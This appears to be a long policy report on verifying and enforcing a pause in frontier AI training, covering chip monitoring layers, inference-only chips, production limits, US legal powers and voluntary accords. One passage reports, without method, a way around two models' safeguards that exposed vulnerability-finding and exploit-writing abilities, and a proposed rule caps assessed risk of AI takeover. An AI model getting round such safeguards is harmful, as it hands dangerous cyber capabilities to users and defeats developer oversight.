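*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cuts the time needed to prove an inference by Llama-2-7B, a small model, from minutes to milliseconds. The method checks only randomly chosen parts of the calculation, so it gives a weaker guarantee than a proof of the whole calculation. Speed may no longer be the main obstacle, but existing proofs don't reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips, and bugs in proof software have sometimes let people prove false statements.

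### Six layers

Every check described so far has a gap, so it is natural to combine several. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six layers for overseeing projects that use thousands of chips for months. They believe each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | Strength | Weakness | Readiness |
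|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Closest view of what chips do | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing | Basic versions common, stronger ones need research |
| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips | Taps and analysis need development |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Can be added to existing chips | Estimates are hard to interpret; analysis needs trusted computers | Significant research needed |
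| Whistleblowers | Can report any kind of violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Ready to introduce |
| Interviews | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully | Ready to introduce |
| National intelligence | Doesn't need the other side's consent | Hard for third parties to confirm | Already in use |

The layers help because they fail for different reasons. A backdoor in a chip can falsify the chip's own report but not the signal that another party's tap picks up from a fibre-optic cable. A tap may miss a run that stays inside the building, but a power meter could show that the chips were busier than logged. An engineer who knows about the run can report it even if every device gives a false reading. Devices can also provide evidence when engineers are too frightened to talk.

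Six layers that each missed half of all violations would together miss only 1 in 64 if they were independent. They aren't fully independent. The tap and sensor layers both rely on small computer clusters that each side trusts to analyse their data, so one successful attack on those clusters could defeat both layers. A state could also tamper with its data centres while forbidding its engineers to talk. Baker and colleagues expect the chip, tap and sensor layers to remain possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but had not built or tested those solutions.

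The equipment looks inexpensive. Cankaya wants the added hardware to cost less than 10% of what the chips it monitors cost, and ideally less than 1%, with installation in weeks or months. His estimates for taps fit within that, but nobody has estimated the cost of a complete system from experience. The guards, the slower software and the idle time during wipes could easily cost more than the devices.

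### What engineers have built

In the summer of 2026, Amodo Design was building a pilot that combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes work by Lucid Computing, a start-up that has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. The field most needs this kind of test, because an inventor's own trial is weak evidence that equipment can withstand a determined opponent. Both companies sell or hope to sell this technology, and neither had reported a complete system that survived such an attack.

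Several parts of the design remain unproven. According to Cankaya, nobody has shown that a timed question sent over a network can tell whether data is in one server's memory or its neighbour's. A wipe needs this ability if the two servers stay connected. Tapping copper cables inside racks would take at least a year to prepare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that monitoring all inference requires the verifier to know about every running copy of a model. It suggests preventing weights from leaving a data centre and then watching it closely.

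The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of compute between training and inference as verifiable now or in the near future. That is reasonable for a company that lets inspectors read its job records, but on present evidence it is too optimistic for a hostile state that controls the building, the staff and the chips.

A pause that began before these systems were ready would have to rely on blunter methods. Companies could switch off their largest training clusters and unplug the backend cables at the remaining sites, and inspectors could check that the sockets were empty. Engineers could then add taps at the boundary, using parts already on sale, and start storing hashes before the software to analyse them was finished. A company that trained in secret during those months would know that a better check might later expose it.

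## Limiting the production of chips that can train

Inspectors would have less to check if factories stopped making chips that can train a frontier model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies a pause between two leading AI powers, gives another reason to limit production. If both countries keep adding chips during a pause, either could later cheat more quickly, even without improving its models. Suppose a forbidden run would take one country 12 months with the chips it has today. If its stock of chips doubles every year, then after three years the same run would take six weeks, and its rival might not notice in time.

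### Where there are few suppliers

To make a chip, a factory uses a lithography machine to print circuits on a silicon wafer with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* says each machine costs about $200 million. Each is shipped in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to an article in Mint. A manufacturer then cuts the printed wafer into processors and packages each one with high-bandwidth memory. The last column of the table is a rough estimate.

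| Step | Main suppliers | Governments with most control | Time before a stop cuts the supply of AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss | Germany | Years |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands, United States | Years |
| Advanced chip factories | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Months |
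| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Taiwan | Weeks to months |

According to the United Nations, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The United States has influence over ASML and TSMC because both depend on American technology. China has some influence too, since it refines most of the rare earths that the industry needs.

Stopping sales of EUV machines would work slowly, because factories would keep the machines they have, and it would also affect phones and laptops. The factory is a better place to intervene. It cannot make a chip without the chip's complete layout, so inspectors could compare each layout with a list of permitted designs and count the wafers.

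### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Two of them, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described it to Nautilus, and they and an economist set out the main steps in Mint:

1. The United States, China and preferably other states stop the production of training-capable chips, such as those Nvidia sells for large data centres.
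2. Governments register the vast majority of existing chips and check that nobody is using them for forbidden training.
3. Factories make inference-only chips, which run approved models quickly but are impractical for training new ones.
4. As these arrive, owners retire their training-capable chips.
5. Scientists may still use training-capable chips for declared, transparent research at internationally governed sites, which the authors call "scientific preserves".

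Monitoring would become easier over time because fewer chips could train. Replacement chips would also keep AI services running if monitoring failed. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states that don't trust the monitoring of existing chips might have to switch them off and lose the economic benefits of inference.

Safety researchers would depend on the preserves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares a pause in which all compute serves customers with one in which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety research. Inference-only chips suit the first kind of pause much better, because many safety experiments involve training, such as tests of whether a new method makes a model less deceptive. A preserve large enough for such experiments on frontier models might also be large enough to train a stronger model, so it would need very close inspection.

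### What training needs and inference does not

Holliday told Nautilus that inference-only chips would restrict certain operations that training requires, but he did not name them. Training and inference both include a forward pass, in which the chip multiplies the input by the model's weights to produce an output. The candidates for restriction are the steps that training adds: a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and an update, which changes the weights. For each weight and token, the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP and the backward pass about 4.

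Training also needs more memory than inference. In a common training method, the chips store each weight, its gradient and running averages of earlier gradients, which together take about 16 bytes per weight, compared with one or two for inference. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs about 16 terabytes for training and one or two for inference.

A designer can't just leave out the arithmetic of the backward pass, because it consists mostly of the same matrix multiplication as the forward pass. The design has to withhold something else:

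| Design | What the chip cannot do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights etched into the circuit | Change its main weights | Nobody can repair or replace the model |
| Approved weights only | Load a model without an official signature | Someone may break the check or steal the signing key |
| Slow links between chips | Exchange gradients quickly | Some training methods need little communication |

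Etching a model's weights into the chip gives the strongest protection, and a Toronto start-up called Taalas has built such a chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes Taalas's HC1, which permanently stores Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. Taalas claims the chip produces 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, though nobody had published an independent test at the time. At the same density, a trillion-weight model would need about 125 chips working together.

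The HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. Governments could therefore restrict both to supervised sites and still allow chips like it. This would be easier than judging every design. The chip has rewritable memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour. Adapters would let a developer correct some faults, but they could also add improvements trained elsewhere, so a regulator would have to approve them as well.

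A chip that accepts only approved weights would be more flexible, because an authority could approve a safer version later. The chip would check a digital signature before loading a model. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a related design, in which the chip generates a 128-bit random number and works only if it receives a licence signed for that number. The public key that checks the signature is part of the circuit, so software cannot replace it. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that any of them would fit a new number is about 1 in 10^25. An attacker would have a better chance by tampering with the circuit or stealing the private key. This licence only switches the chip on or off. To prevent training, the signature would also have to cover the weights and the program.

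Limiting communication between chips is the least promising option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a proposal to keep chips' communication outside an authorised group below 1 gigabyte per second. It notes that chips with built-in networking limits do not exist and that new training methods are making such limits less useful.

Chips that companies already sell for inference don't solve the problem. Cerebras's very fast inference chips, for example, can also train. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* explains that Nvidia now combines graphics chips, which read the prompt, with specialised chips from Groq, which generate the answer. The graphics chips can train, and reading a prompt is much like the forward pass of training. An inference-only replacement for them would have to read prompts quickly without being able to do the rest of training.

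### Could it last a decade?

The authors claim that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten think that verifiers could find most sites with more than about 10,000 chips, unless someone deliberately hides them. If a run like GPT-6 Astra's needs 100,000 chips today, in line with Fithian's estimate, the time until a violator could repeat it with 10,000 depends on the yearly gain in efficiency:

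| Gain in efficiency per year | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years | Years until 10,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 31,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 13,000 | 1,700 | 5.7 |
| 100% | 3,100 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 200% | 410 | 2 | 2.1 |

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, an efficiency gain of nearly 200% a year. A pause would slow these gains by an unknown amount, because researchers test new methods in large training runs. The authors start from a premise more favourable to a pause, that a model significantly beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. If such a model needed 300,000 chips at the start, the pause would last ten years if efficiency improved by no more than 40% a year.

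Even a hardwired pause would probably require limits on research, although these would be hard to check. *Article VIII* of a draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It campaign website would restrict research into more efficient AI development, distributed training and better manufacturing of AI chips.

Existing chips will not wear out quickly enough on their own. If 10% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch's count broke down every year, about 7 million would still work after a decade, and the number would take 50 years to fall to 100,000. At 30% a year, it would take 15 years. Chips in storage would probably last longer than chips in constant use. Owners would therefore have to hand over or destroy working chips, and governments would probably have to compensate them. The authors acknowledge that the pause may fail without a sufficiently complete census of chips.

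*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that designing and making new hardware usually takes years, and that replacing old hardware takes longer still. If factories kept making training-capable chips for two more years and the stock doubled each year, there would be about 80 million chips to retire. Stopping production immediately would be better for the pause, and chips no longer needed for training could serve customers in the meantime.

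China could eventually produce its own training-capable chips. Fithian says it can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still imports other components. In late 2025 the press reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced a working chip. Ten years is a long time to assume that they will fail. The authors assume that China and the United States both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has done so, which avoids relying on China's failure to make the chips. Inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

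Inference-time scaling could still make AI more capable without new training. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that it can give frontier-level ability to a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and faster inference chips would make such scaling cheaper. Holliday is right that AI models could not practically train their successors on inference chips, but the models could still search for better algorithms. Someone could then use those algorithms on hidden training-capable chips or after the pause.

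### Who would gain and who would lose

A hardwired pause would protect companies with approved models, because no newcomer could train a competing model. The paper warns that these companies could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulate them. Etched weights would make this worse, since a customer who bought thousands of chips containing one company's model would have to replace them to switch to another.

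Governments could limit prices or make developers license their models to several chip makers. Approving models whose weights anyone can download would create more competition, but it would also give violators a strong model that they could improve using hidden chips. Selling etched chips carries some of the same risk, because a well-equipped laboratory might be able to read the weights from the circuit. The owner of an etched chip could also keep using a model after its developer had found a dangerous flaw.

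Chip makers would lose their most valuable product. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* attributes much of Nvidia's lead in training to its early supply of high-bandwidth memory and its investment in networking, neither of which a chip like the HC1 needs. TSMC would fare better because it could manufacture the replacements, as it already does for Taalas.

A ban on making training chips would hurt chip makers much more than talk of pausing training has. After Amodei called for slower progress in September, Nvidia's shares fell by 3%, AMD's by 4% and Intel's by 6% in a day, according to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis expected no material slowdown in AI companies' growth, since they could continue to sell access to their current models.

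### Controls aimed at a rival

Governments already restrict the supply of AI chips, though not to pause AI training. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips and many chip-making tools to China, and the Netherlands does not let ASML sell EUV machines there. Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries* describes the American aim as preventing Chinese laboratories from training frontier models and running models at scale.

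Two bills would tighten the restrictions. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American limits on selling chip-making tools to China. Neither had become law by 30 November, when Amodei published an essay calling for both and for the Chip Security Act. Mowshowitz links the request to the annual defence bill.

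Amodei supports these export controls and opposes a pause, but the two policies would have different effects. The controls leave American companies free to train larger models, so they widen the American lead without slowing the frontier. They also restrict China's use of existing models, which a hardwired pause would allow. China gains nothing by complying and has a strong incentive to build its own supply chain, which would make a later limit on production harder to enforce. The United States can also relax its controls for commercial reasons. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue, a sale that would have violated a limit that applied to everyone.

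Supporters of controls reply that a shortage of chips gives China a reason to negotiate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) instead wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, to show that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume development and try to slow China down only if China seemed determined to race, and even then he would develop as slowly as possible without losing.

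The same licensing system could serve either purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes denying advanced chips to any state without internationally certified regulation of frontier AI. China, which current controls single out by name, could then qualify by changing its rules. Officials would still have to check where chips were, who had them and what the chips were being used for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to check all three that governments or exporters could introduce in about a year, and suggests that these could also help monitor an international agreement.

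## What a government could order at home

A government that wants to halt a training run needs a legal power that applies inside the company. The US government has not yet used one for this purpose. It came closest in June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied export controls, normally used for goods such as chips, to two of Anthropic's models.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 or giving any foreign national access to either, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another American company had warned senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards that gave users access to abilities such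 as finding unknown software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026).

Anthropic said it could not block foreigners alone at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Two weeks later a second letter exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) records that the department withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

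The letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an export will serve military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia. The department regularly sends these "is-informed" letters to chip companies about particular customers. The Anthropic letter instead required permission for every foreigner, including people from allied countries such as Canada.

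Lawyers disagree about whether using a model is an export. The regulations treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release is a considerable stretch. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software was not an export. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had the power to restrict remote use.

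The department could reply that foreign laboratories with access to the model can distil it. The regulations do not favour this argument, because they exclude object code (the version of a program that a computer runs) from the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the original program from it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item, but the letter named no such item. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the directive a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

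Even a lawful order of this kind would not have stopped Anthropic from training. An export requires a recipient, and a company that trains a model on American chips with American staff doesn't send it to anyone. The letter also named only two finished models, not their successors. Locking foreign employees out of Mythos 5 for two weeks may have slowed some research, but switching off a popular model also frees chips for training. If 60,000 chips had been serving the two models, they could have performed nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP of training in 18 days at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, which is almost four times the European Union's threshold.

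### Which existing powers reach a training run

Other powers have different limits. The table's estimates of speed and legal risk are rough because no government has used any of these powers to stop a frontier training run.

| Power | Trigger | Does it reach a training run? | Speed | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Security risk from a transfer to foreigners | Only by excluding foreign staff | Same day | High for use of a model, lower for weights |
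| Defense Production Act | Needs of national defence | Perhaps, by assigning the chips to other work | Days or weeks | High |
| Emergency economic powers | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Only if a foreigner has an interest in it | Days or weeks | High |
| EU AI Act | Breach of duties, or serious systemic risk | Indirectly, by closing the EU market | Months | Low for sales, high for training abroad |
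| California and New York laws | Missing safety plans, false statements, unreported incidents | No | Months | Low |
| Court injunction | Probable breach of law and serious harm | Yes, if a judge agrees | Days to months | High |
| Electricity and building permits | Grid emergency or breach of a permit | Yes, but it stops everything at the site | Minutes for power, months for permits | High if the stated reason is a pretext |

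The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of other business and allocate materials, services and facilities. A president might direct a data centre to give all its computing time to government cybersecurity work, leaving none for training. The AI Futures Project mentions the Act as a possible way to control the supply of compute. But Congress wrote the Act to get things made, and nobody has tested in court whether it also allows an order to leave chips idle. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Courts could likewise block a president who read the Act too broadly.

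The Defense Production Act provides a better basis for demanding information than for halting a training run. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A reporting rule would not halt a run, but officials need to know that a run exists before they can act against it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury already uses this power to restrict some cloud services to Russia. The president could use it to cut a developer off from a foreign customer or partner, but it is poorly suited to stopping a purely American training run. The Act also forbids controls on "informational materials", which may include a model and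 its answers, according to the Harvard Law Review.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has no clear power to halt a training run in Texas. It can threaten to keep the finished model off the EU market, which has about 450 million people. That threat would matter much more to a company that trains models to sell than to one that wants a model for its own research.

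California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law lets an official stop training. California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and its training, and would have let the attorney general ask a court to intervene. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (May 2026) lists Illinois laws on biometric data and employment, which mainly govern how companies use AI.

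### Asking a judge

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is the existing power that applies most directly to training. On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. He cites the company's warnings as evidence and claims that its leaders have asked the government "to tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that policy should cover the whole industry and that the company had already paused training its most capable models.

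The motion was still pending in mid-November, more than six weeks later, and by then OpenAI had ended its pause. An order might have limited reach. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out that the consumer-protection law Uthmeier cites provides for injunctions effective "throughout the state", but OpenAI does much of its training outside Florida.

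A group of non-profits asked for a much broader order on 12 November. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's law against unfair business practices, seeking to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Eight states had sued OpenAI in October. Among other things, they seek an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

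The order the non-profits seek would be a real pause, but they face serious obstacles. California generally lets a private group bring this kind of claim only if it has lost money or property. No statute makes it illegal to train a frontier model, so the judge would have to accept that training is a public nuisance or otherwise unlawful. The judge would also have to decide when one model is "more capable" than another, probably with help from a technical expert. Because each company's limit would be its own best model, the order would preserve the five defendants' current ranking, while any company outside the lawsuit could overtake them.

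### Cutting the power

A utility can stop a data centre within minutes by disconnecting it, but it needs a legal reason. Under a 2025 Texas law, the grid operator can cut off new customers of 75 MW or more during a power emergency, but an unsafe training run would not count as one. Local governments can refuse building permits for new data centres, and environmental agencies can refuse permits for gas turbines. These refusals slow future growth, but a company that already has 100,000 chips can keep using them.

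An official who revoked a valid electricity or building permit to stop AI training would probably lose in court. Cutting power to a data center would also interrupt service to hospitals and businesses that use models hosted there. It would work better as a way to enforce a lawful order that a company had ignored.

### Four designs for a pacing law

The AI Futures Project has proposed four rules that the US government could adopt, roughly in order of difficulty. The first is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use their chips only to serve outside customers and to leave the rest idle. An auditor would then only need to check whether work came from a genuine customer, not decide whether an experiment counted as safety research.

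Companies could get around this rule by hiring an outside firm to generate training material with their models and send it back. The AI Futures Project would bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customer use. They could still produce a large stock of training data before the rule took effect, and their engineers could make inference more efficient. Without a limit on this preparation, the first training run after the pause would start with better data.

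The second rule would replace the full pause with shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for improving models. Companies would have to publish the results and nearly all the code from the safety share, so rivals could copy the discoveries of any company that used it for capability research. Companies could keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, because too much openness could discourage them from testing safety methods on their most advanced systems. The AI Futures Project would begin with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if companies spent all of it on capability research, and raise it once the rule was producing mostly safety research.

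A limit set as a percentage of a company's chips becomes less restrictive as the company grows. If a company has 200,000 chips, the remaining 5% is 10,000 chips, which would need about four years to match the largest training run with a published compute estimate. If it has a million, the 5% is 50,000 chips, which could match that run in less than ten months. A rule that lasted several years would also need to limit total compute.

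The third rule, an alternative to these shares, would let companies use an AI model in AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. This is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period. It would slow research most if AI were speeding it up dramatically, so the rule is easier to accept for people who doubt that AI will do so. It would not stop anyone from starting a training run.

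The fourth rule would limit risk itself. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would forbid anything above, say, 1% a month. If three companies each operated at that limit, the combined chance of a takeover would reach 40% after about 17 months. The AI Futures Project calls this threshold "enormously high" and chose it as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. A company could meet the limit with a safer but less efficient design, which the other rules would not reward. But nobody has a reliable method for estimating such a risk, and the assessors' estimates could differ by a factor of ten with no way to prove any of them wrong.

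Only the first rule would fully pause frontier training. The AI Futures Project says the government could require pacing today with essentially no further preparation. That may be true of the practical arrangements, but the government's legal authority is much weaker. The project concedes that some versions of its proposal may need approval from Congress, and no existing US legal power clearly allows an agency to tell a company how to divide its chips.

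### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposed law would supply some of the missing authority. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train, use internally or release a new frontier model, and disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or an organisation it licenses, tests models and audits companies. The authorities can block the release, internal use or training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
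3. Companies admit independent evaluators with access close to an employee's.
4. Companies wait before using a much more capable model to build its successor.
5. Models must meet stricter safety and security standards as they become more capable, and the authorities can block those that fail.

The second and fifth principles would apply directly to training runs, unlike the Fable 5 letter. They would let an agency act against one model at a time through a defined administrative procedure. Under a law with these powers, an agency could also impose a moratorium by setting a standard that no company could yet meet. Amodei presumably does not intend this, since he opposes a pause.

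Enforcement depends largely on who judges the evidence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the principles but asks how they would be enforced, since a company could write a risk report that met the formal requirements but revealed little. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and a separate internal policy. An agency could reduce this problem by running its own tests and requiring companies to hand over the records behind their reports.

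A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligent AI rather than pause training, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The ban would still need a rule for stopping training before it produces a superintelligent system.

### Congress and the states

The most detailed federal proposal of 2026 would regulate training without giving officials an obvious way to stop it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive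 Discussion Draft* (2026).

The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. This pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could remove a state's power to order a pause before any federal agency had the same power. Obernolte and Trahan also worked together on the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that by November Trahan was rewriting that bill to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The new version would require audits and disclosure when AI helps build new models. Amodei likewise wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

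The Senate rejected a broad federal override of state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding grants from states that kept them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In January the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge these laws, but by May other agencies had not finished the work the order required. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so states remain free to legislate unless Congress or a court stops them.

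A federal law allowing officials to halt training would need Republican support, and probably Trump's signature. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November and will have at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. They will be able to hold hearings and pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats also won full control of six more states, so a state might act first.

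### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not appoint a government auditor or specify a common way to test models.

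The government and the companies added dates to the companies' commitments on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce a process for controlling what its models can access. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make it easier to check whether the companies have kept their promises. None of them concerns a pause, so a company could meet them all while training a larger model than any it has trained before.

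Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties for a company that ignores its promises, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders. Trump's adviser David Sacks argues that existing law would punish companies for neglecting safety, though usually only after someone has suffered harm. The Federal Trade Commission can punish deceptive business practices, so it might act against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but it could do little about one that openly left the Accord.

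The Accord also leaves out two important suppliers of computing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both companies rent data centres to AI developers and could stop a customer's training run if the government had the power to order it.

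### Penalties that would matter

Most existing fines are too small to deter a frontier developer. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fine of $1 million a day throughout a 145-day training run would total $145 million, about one day's revenue. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. A company that expected the new model to give it a lasting lead might treat either as a business expense.

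Executives would find personal liability harder to ignore. Wilful violations of American export law carry up to 20 years in prison, and a judge can jail someone for defying an injunction. A pause law could make executives certify each month that no forbidden run had taken place, with criminal penalties for knowingly lying. It would also give engineers' warnings more weight, because an executive who had received one could not claim ignorance.

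An authority could also take away what the company hoped to gain by ordering it to delete the forbidden model's weights, along with models distilled from it. In a small precedent from 2021, the photo-storage company Everalbum settled a Federal Trade Commission case by agreeing to delete face-recognition models developed with its users' photos. Deletion would prevent the company from openly selling the model, though researchers would keep what they learned from the run and inspectors would struggle to prove that no copy remained.

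### Orders to cloud providers

Some developers rent much of their computing capacity, so a government could send an order to the data centre's owner as well as the developer. The provider knows how many chips a customer has and can disconnect them. A law could set out the procedure in advance:

1. The developer registers any run above the compute threshold with both the authority and the provider.
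2. If the authority orders a stop, the provider saves the job records and keeps a sealed copy of the latest weights.
3. It disconnects the training cluster but leaves the machines that serve customers running.
4. An inspector checks the power use and confirms that the chips are idle.
5. Other providers receive notice, so that the developer cannot move the run to rented chips elsewhere.

The government has already begun to regulate rented computing for foreign customers. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule addressing a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, according to Lau and colleagues. Controlling an American customer's use of American chips would need a different legal basis. Regulating rented computing is also less useful against a company such as Google, which owns its data centres and would receive the order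 as both provider and developer.

### Appeals and political misuse

A company needs a quick way to challenge an order, but it should have to stop training in the meantime, because the run could otherwise finish before the court ruled. Stopping is usually reversible, because developers save the weights regularly and can continue from the last copy. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a mistaken ten-day stop would waste about $48 million of computing time, which the government could repay. A reasonable rule would make an order effective immediately and require a hearing within days, before judges cleared to see classified evidence.

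American export law offers much less protection. It exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency, so companies are left with narrower claims, such as that the department exceeded its authority. The letter to Anthropic was also secret until Bloomberg published it four days later. If a pause order worked this way, competitors and the public could not tell whether the government was responding to a danger or punishing a company.

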